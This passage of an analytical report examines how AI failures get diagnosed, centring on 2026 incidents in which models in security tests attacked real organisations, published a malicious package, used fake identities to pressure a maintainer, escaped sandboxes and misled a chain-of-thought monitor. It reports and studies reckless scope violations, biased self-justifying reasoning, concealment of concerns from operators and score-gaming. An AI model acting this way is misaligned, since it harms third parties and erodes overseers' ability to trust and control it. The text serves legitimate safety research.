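Oddness was a poor guide to the cause. Thai characters, goblins and South African politics all turned up where they didn't belong, but the causes were, respectively, a chip setting, a training reward and a written instruction. Ordinary-looking failures also had varied causes. In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse, and Tessl (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the decline to prompt changes, caching bugs and altered reasoning settings. One new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Tests before release showed no harm, but ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that later tests on a broader set of tasks showed a 3% drop linked to that line. Users described the spring decline in much the same way as they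 had described the effects of server faults the previous summer.

The pattern of failures was more informative. If a model fails on one kind of hardware but works normally on another, the model is an unlikely cause. Failures that appear with a particular personality or prompt suggest a problem in the instructions or in training linked to them, and both can be involved, as they were with the goblins. Failures that begin with a new model version are harder to interpret, because the company may have changed the prompt and the serving software at the same time. Rollbacks are also hard to interpret if they reverse several changes at once.

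Change logs help only if somebody connects the right entry with the complaints. Anthropic missed the connection on 29 August, when the change in traffic looked routine. The companies also seem to have diagnosed more visible failures faster. xAI took two days to explain Grok's replies, which users were seeing in all sorts of conversations, whereas OpenAI took months to explain occasional mentions of goblins.

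### The limits of companies investigating themselves

In all these cases, the company investigated its own assistant, chose what to publish and had something to gain from the label. Anthropic attributed Claude's problems to "infrastructure bugs", which countered the accusation that it had deliberately made Claude worse. xAI called the change to Grok "unauthorized", which placed it outside company policy. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* points out that xAI's statement didn't identify who had made the change. OpenAI acknowledged its testers' unease about GPT-4o, but only interviews with employees revealed the internal discussion of flattery and the part that daily use had played. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, so how it describes ChatGPT's failures could matter in court.

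OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its testers, and Anthropic admitted that its own tests had missed the faults. Such admissions make a company look worse, so they deserve more trust than a label that suits the company. Evidence that others can check deserves even more. The compiler's engineers could run Anthropic's short program themselves. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction against goblins, so users can check whether GPT-5.5 still has the habit, but they can't inspect the reward that OpenAI blames for it.

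In May, xAI promised a public record of Grok's prompts so that people could review changes to them. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched that record for the line about political correctness, one of the instructions that xAI blamed in July, and didn't find it. The line may have come from old code that the record didn't cover.

Companies are also more likely to publish the cases they have solved, because a company that never finds the cause of a failure has little to report. Anthropic said that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. Like the incident databases, these cases therefore can't show whether server faults or learned dispositions are more common. Published explanations may also change. Anthropic's count of faults rose from two to three in just over a week, and companies revised their diagnoses of the 2026 incidents in cybersecurity tests.

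## The 2026 cybersecurity test incidents and their changed diagnosis

Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. On 30 July 2026, the company attributed this mainly to faults in the set-up of the tests. Its researchers then went back to the records, questioned the models about what they were doing, and reran the models with edited evidence. On 9 September, the company classed the models' behaviour as misalignment.

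The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Developers use them to learn how dangerous a model could be if an attacker used it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

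The incidents involved three models. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with the same name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target, searched for it and broke into an unrelated company's system.

### The July diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The company argued that the models had followed their instructions, but that the testers had given them false information in the prompt. It also argued that a capture-the-flag exercise is by design an instruction to attack something. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag. Practice networks often contain realistic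 details, so a realistic target wouldn't have shown a model that it had left the exercise.

According to the July account, the lengths Mythos 5 went to still fell short of ideal behaviour. The account also records that, early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would not be acceptable. The model then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems around it correctly gave the year as 2026.

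The claim about what the models believed was the weak point, because it rested mainly on what they had written in their chains of thought. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both an operational security failure and two alignment problems, and added that the test set-up had contributed to the behaviour. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

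The September assessment names two forms of misalignment. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify an action. Recklessness means continuing to attempt a task even when this could cause harm. The assessment also reports a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has examined it in less depth.

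### Evidence that changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did

Most of the new evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers took the outputs that the model had received from other systems during the run and showed each one, without its context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real, had described 72% as part of the simulation, and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

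Part of this gap comes from the method, because the copies were answering a direct question, while the original model commented only when its reasoning touched on the subject. But even among the outputs on which the original model took a view, it labelled fewer than 2% as real. The copies also didn't know how the run had ended, so hindsight can't explain their answers.

The original model did have one piece of evidence that the copies lacked, which was the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. A simple calculation shows how far that could excuse it. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new sign was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the environment was real after n signs are

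odds = (1/99) × 4^n

After one sign, the probability that the environment is real is only about 4%, so dismissing the sign is reasonable. The probability rises to about 72% after four signs and about 98% after six. These figures are invented and treat the signs as independent, whereas a very elaborate simulation would produce many of them together. Even so, the false prompt is a better excuse for dismissing the first few signs than for dismissing nearly all of them over more than 1,800 actions.

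The researchers then reran the model from two points in the run, after editing what it had just seen to make the environment look more real or more fake. At the later point, just before the model committed to publishing the package, signs that the environment was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went on to act outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with either kind of edit. At the earlier point, before it had done anything harmful, it went on to act outside the test environment in 74% to 89% of reruns, and the edits again had no significant effect.

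This is the best evidence against the July diagnosis. If the model had attacked only because it took the target for a simulation, making it doubt the simulation should have reduced the attacks. The reruns also count against a decoding accident, since a step that recurs almost half the time is too common to be an unlucky sample. However, the model could write that a target might be real without concluding that it was. Anthropic also warns that its reruns started partway through a run, so the model may have been continuing a course set earlier in the record.

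A more explicit edit had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its actions therefore depended on whether the target was real, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. That fits the ordinary meaning of recklessness. A driver who won't stop reversing unless certain that someone is behind the car is reckless, even if the driver sincerely thinks the road is probably clear.

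Reminders about scope worked for a short time. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between this message and the harmful step.

| Turns between the reminder and the harmful step | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs the instruction, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The result is worrying for assistants that work for hours after reading their instructions. But in this experiment the model was already well off course when it received the reminder. The reruns did not test setting a clear limit at the start, which might have kept the model from going off course at all.

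### Why a stated belief is weak evidence of a belief

The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

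The share then jumped to about 40% after the second compaction, a step in which software replaces a long record with a summary so that the model can keep working. Nothing about the internet had changed, so the wording of the summary or the loss of detail must have affected the answers. This makes it hard to say that the model held a single belief throughout the run.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. It did so in 27% of those answers, compared with 13% of its ordinary ones. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with people. That may be right, but an offer of privacy can also suggest that the questioner expects a confession, and a model that tends to give people what they seem to want would then acknowledge harm more often too.

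When the model conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2% without new evidence. This exchange is more telling than the private notes because the two answers can't both be honest reports of the same estimate.

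Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's activations. One tool translates activations into short written descriptions. These descriptions contained signs that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly wrote that it was simulated. They also repeatedly described the model's reasoning as rationalisation in 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) where it denied doing harm.

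Anthropic is right to treat these results as weak evidence. The tool can make things up, and even an accurate description, such as "building a justification for continuing", may only summarize the text, since the model was writing out an argument for continuing.

The evidence is consistent with at least three accounts. The model may have been sincerely wrong, because its earlier conclusion biased how it interpreted everything it saw afterwards. It may have recognised that the systems were real and written otherwise. Or training may have given it one set of habits for answering questions and another for pursuing long tasks, with no settled belief behind either. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, which counts somewhat against the second account. Google DeepMind's scheme classifies failures by what the system knew, so its label would depend on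 which account is true. Anthropic's label applies in all three cases, because a disposition to interpret evidence conveniently and continue with the task is unwanted in each.

Relying on a model's own statements can also make a safeguard fail. Anthropic tested one of its models as a monitor that reads other models' records and flags dangerous activity. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's chain of thought, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to judge the actions harmless. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%.

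A monitor probably needs to judge a model's actions both with and without the model's explanation, because hiding the reasoning doesn't work in every case. The research model's actions alone didn't trigger the monitor, which would have caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote about the harm it had done.

### How the three models differed

The three models that Anthropic examined in depth went wrong in different ways, and different edits stopped them.

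| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about its targets | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Evidence labelled real during the run | 1% | 31% | Not reported |
| Same evidence judged real out of context | 79% | 66% | Not reported |
| Effect of added signs of reality | Changed its statements, not its actions | Stopped the attack when unambiguous | None |
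| Other edits that stopped it | A fresh reminder of the scope | Permission to end the task | A notice that it had no permission |

The first two models' figures for evidence labelled during the run are not strictly comparable. The research model's 31% covers only a period when it was openly debating whether the internet was real, a question Mythos 5 hardly discussed.

In July, Anthropic had drawn some encouragement from the research model, because it was the newest of the three and stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. The reruns made this look more like luck. Starting from the moment of recognition, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. A 5.5% chance can still add up over a long run. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent chance of that size, the probability of stopping within 120 actions would be

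1 − (1 − 0.055)^12 ≈ 0.49

But if a model that fails to stop once is likely to fail the next time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which description is more accurate.

The research model nevertheless responded to evidence. It never backed away when the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and it always backed away when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. It was also more willing to abandon the task than the original run suggested. When the researchers gave it a command for ending the task without penalty if the test environment had failed, it used the command in every rerun from the point where its target had disappeared. Part of the problem was that the model had no approved way to give up. An investigator who saw only the original run might miss this and conclude that the model was determined to win by any means.

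The Opus 4.7 case is the strongest example of unclear instructions. When questioned during the attack, the model said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to enter the company's systems. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns. Adding an official record that the website belonged to an established business made no difference, since the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read pages or data. A direct note from the operator that access was prohibited cut the rate to zero.

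The instructions don't explain everything, because Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or who had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of reruns, judging by its reasoning. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, it always conceded that nobody had. A careful human tester would probably have asked this before entering a live company's database. In Reason's terms, Opus 4.7 made a mistake about the rules and Mythos 5 came closer to a violation, although we would need to know what Mythos 5 had registered to call it one.

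### The UK AI Security Institute's case

A similar incident occurred in late July at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but the institute had connected its tests to the internet on purpose. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at a security challenge, and in 10 of those attempts a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

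The set-up contributed here too. In some runs a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But UK AISI reports that the model behaved the same way in other runs, where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. In August the institute was still unsure how far the model had recognised that it was dealing with real people.

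Researchers at the institute then ran experiments like Anthropic's. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary the model received of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. A separate simulator supplied all the responses, so the reruns could not affect anyone.

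With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every rerun. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns. With so few reruns, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

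This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear statement stopped the model from publishing its package. Where the information appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the newest output, while UK AISI's edits were part of a long summary that also contained statements suggesting the opposite. Reminders that lose their effect within three turns would produce a similar difference. The two teams also studied separate incidents, so position may not be the whole explanation.

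Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is equally likely either way and should not change the odds. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is good evidence of bias, because random errors would have supported both conclusions.

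Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in situations where, if asked directly, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic. They suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't test this without details of the training.

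### OpenAI's incident and METR's investigations

OpenAI's incident came first and led Anthropic to search its own records. As Anthropic recounts it, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic stressed that its own models had instead used a connection that someone had left open. Because OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment, their case offers less support for a purely operational explanation, even though the flaw was also a weakness in the containment.

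METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Its findings, published on 26 August, describe many agents acting together rather than a single model pursuing a task. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. If so, the attack arose from a specification gap, because the agents were pursuing the score while the testers wanted to measure skill. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An investigator who relies on transcripts therefore has to check whether they are genuine, as well as whether the reasoning in them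 is sincere.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. UK AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR for a separate review. This access partly addresses doubts about companies investigating themselves. The September diagnosis was also less flattering to Anthropic than the one it replaced.

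### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to measure the tendencies over more than a handful of runs. In one scenario, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task was outside the permitted scope. In a second, a model doing ordinary programming work could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action in the first scenario and tried to cross the sandbox boundary in the second.

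| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the fall from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but the two newer models did no better in the first scenario than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. These figures are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that models steadily improved. The second scenario gives better evidence of a trend. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 performed worst in all its replications, but in this scenario Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did.

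The absolute rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Every model that took a severely harmful action had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated everything as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people as bots or actors.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against disregarding harm done in a simulation that the model has recognised, because Mythos 5 also claimed to be in a simulation when it was not. A model that behaves well only in settings it accepts as real is safe only if it can reliably tell real settings from simulated ones.

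Good results are also harder to interpret when models recognise tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models improved through better training or through greater awareness of being tested. In UK AISI's reruns, Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be evaluating its alignment. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result. Better training should reduce attacks even in runs where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test, whereas test awareness should reduce them only in runs where the model shows such signs.

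The results were less consistent when the researchers replayed the original records with different models. Mythos 5 held back in only about 23% of reruns from the point where it had originally committed to publishing the package, while Opus 5 held back in all of them. But when the researchers gave Opus 5 the research model's record, it almost never held back. How well a model behaves therefore depends heavily on the situation tested.

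### The search for a cause in training

If Mythos 5 had a bad disposition, something in its training should explain it. Anthropic searched and found no single root cause. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. Typically, the model noticed a rule and then argued that breaking it was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check. Since the rate did not rise, training doesn't seem to have rewarded the habit consistently. The rates don't show where the habit came from, and Anthropic is unsure how closely these mild cases relate to the incident.

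In a rarer pattern that looks more like the incident, Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of episodes, mostly in faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. In one episode, it used a colleague's credit card without clear authorisation and justified this by claiming to be in a sandbox. The websites were in fact fake, and Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain.

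The most concrete lead is a decision about the training mix. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises with a real obstacle that rewarded the model only if it accepted failure. The company doubted the quality of these exercises and feared that they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version without them more usable, so Anthropic released that one, a choice it now considers a mistake.

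A later experiment supports that view. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8. The released model scored about 4.1. The exercises therefore seem to reduce the tendency, whatever its cause.

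Anthropic also suspects that rewards for cheating played a part. It deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that were open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary models did. The result makes rewarding cheating a plausible cause of OpenAI's incident, but it explains less about Mythos 5, which was one of the eight ordinary models.

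### The case for each label

Considerable evidence supports the operational diagnosis. None of Anthropic's incidents would have happened if the internet had been sealed off, whatever the models were inclined to do. The prompts contained false information and left the scope open. Several models were also stuck with tasks they could not complete. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when it lost contact with its target, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried seven more times before the run ended. Permission to stop, or a clear prohibition, halted two of the three models studied in depth without any change to the models.

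Anthropic has since told outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and could mislead the model about what is real.

Outside commentators have mostly argued this side. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* calls each condition the incidents shared "a design decision". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says that the tests exposed gaps in how developers monitor and contain such systems. Willison (2026) wrote of UK AISI's incident that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which treats the institute as responsible and the model as its tool. These criticisms are fair, but they are compatible with misalignment, because a poorly contained model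 can also be misaligned.

The case for misalignment rests on how Mythos 5 behaved when the excuses no longer applied. UK AISI had deliberately connected its tests to the internet, and Mythos 5 still acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 attempts. Signs that its targets were real changed what it said much more than what it did. Other models in the same position held back far more often, so the position alone can't explain its behaviour. The evidence that Mythos 5 was reckless is strong. There is also strong evidence that it handled evidence in a biased way, but much weaker evidence that a wish to finish the task caused the bias.

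The same label fits Opus 4.7 less well. The shared name and open scope made it easy to mistake a real company for the assigned target, as the model did, and it stopped when someone told it plainly that it had no permission. A specification gap explains most of this, along with an underlying tendency not to ask about permission. The research model falls between the two. Applying a single diagnosis to all the incidents, whether July's or September's, hides these differences.

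In September, Anthropic still called the configuration error the "proximate cause" and said that it had exposed a second failure in the models. The model's choice to attack could as easily be called the proximate cause, since it came closer to the harm than the open connection did. The label affects whether better containment or better training seems more urgent, but both were needed.
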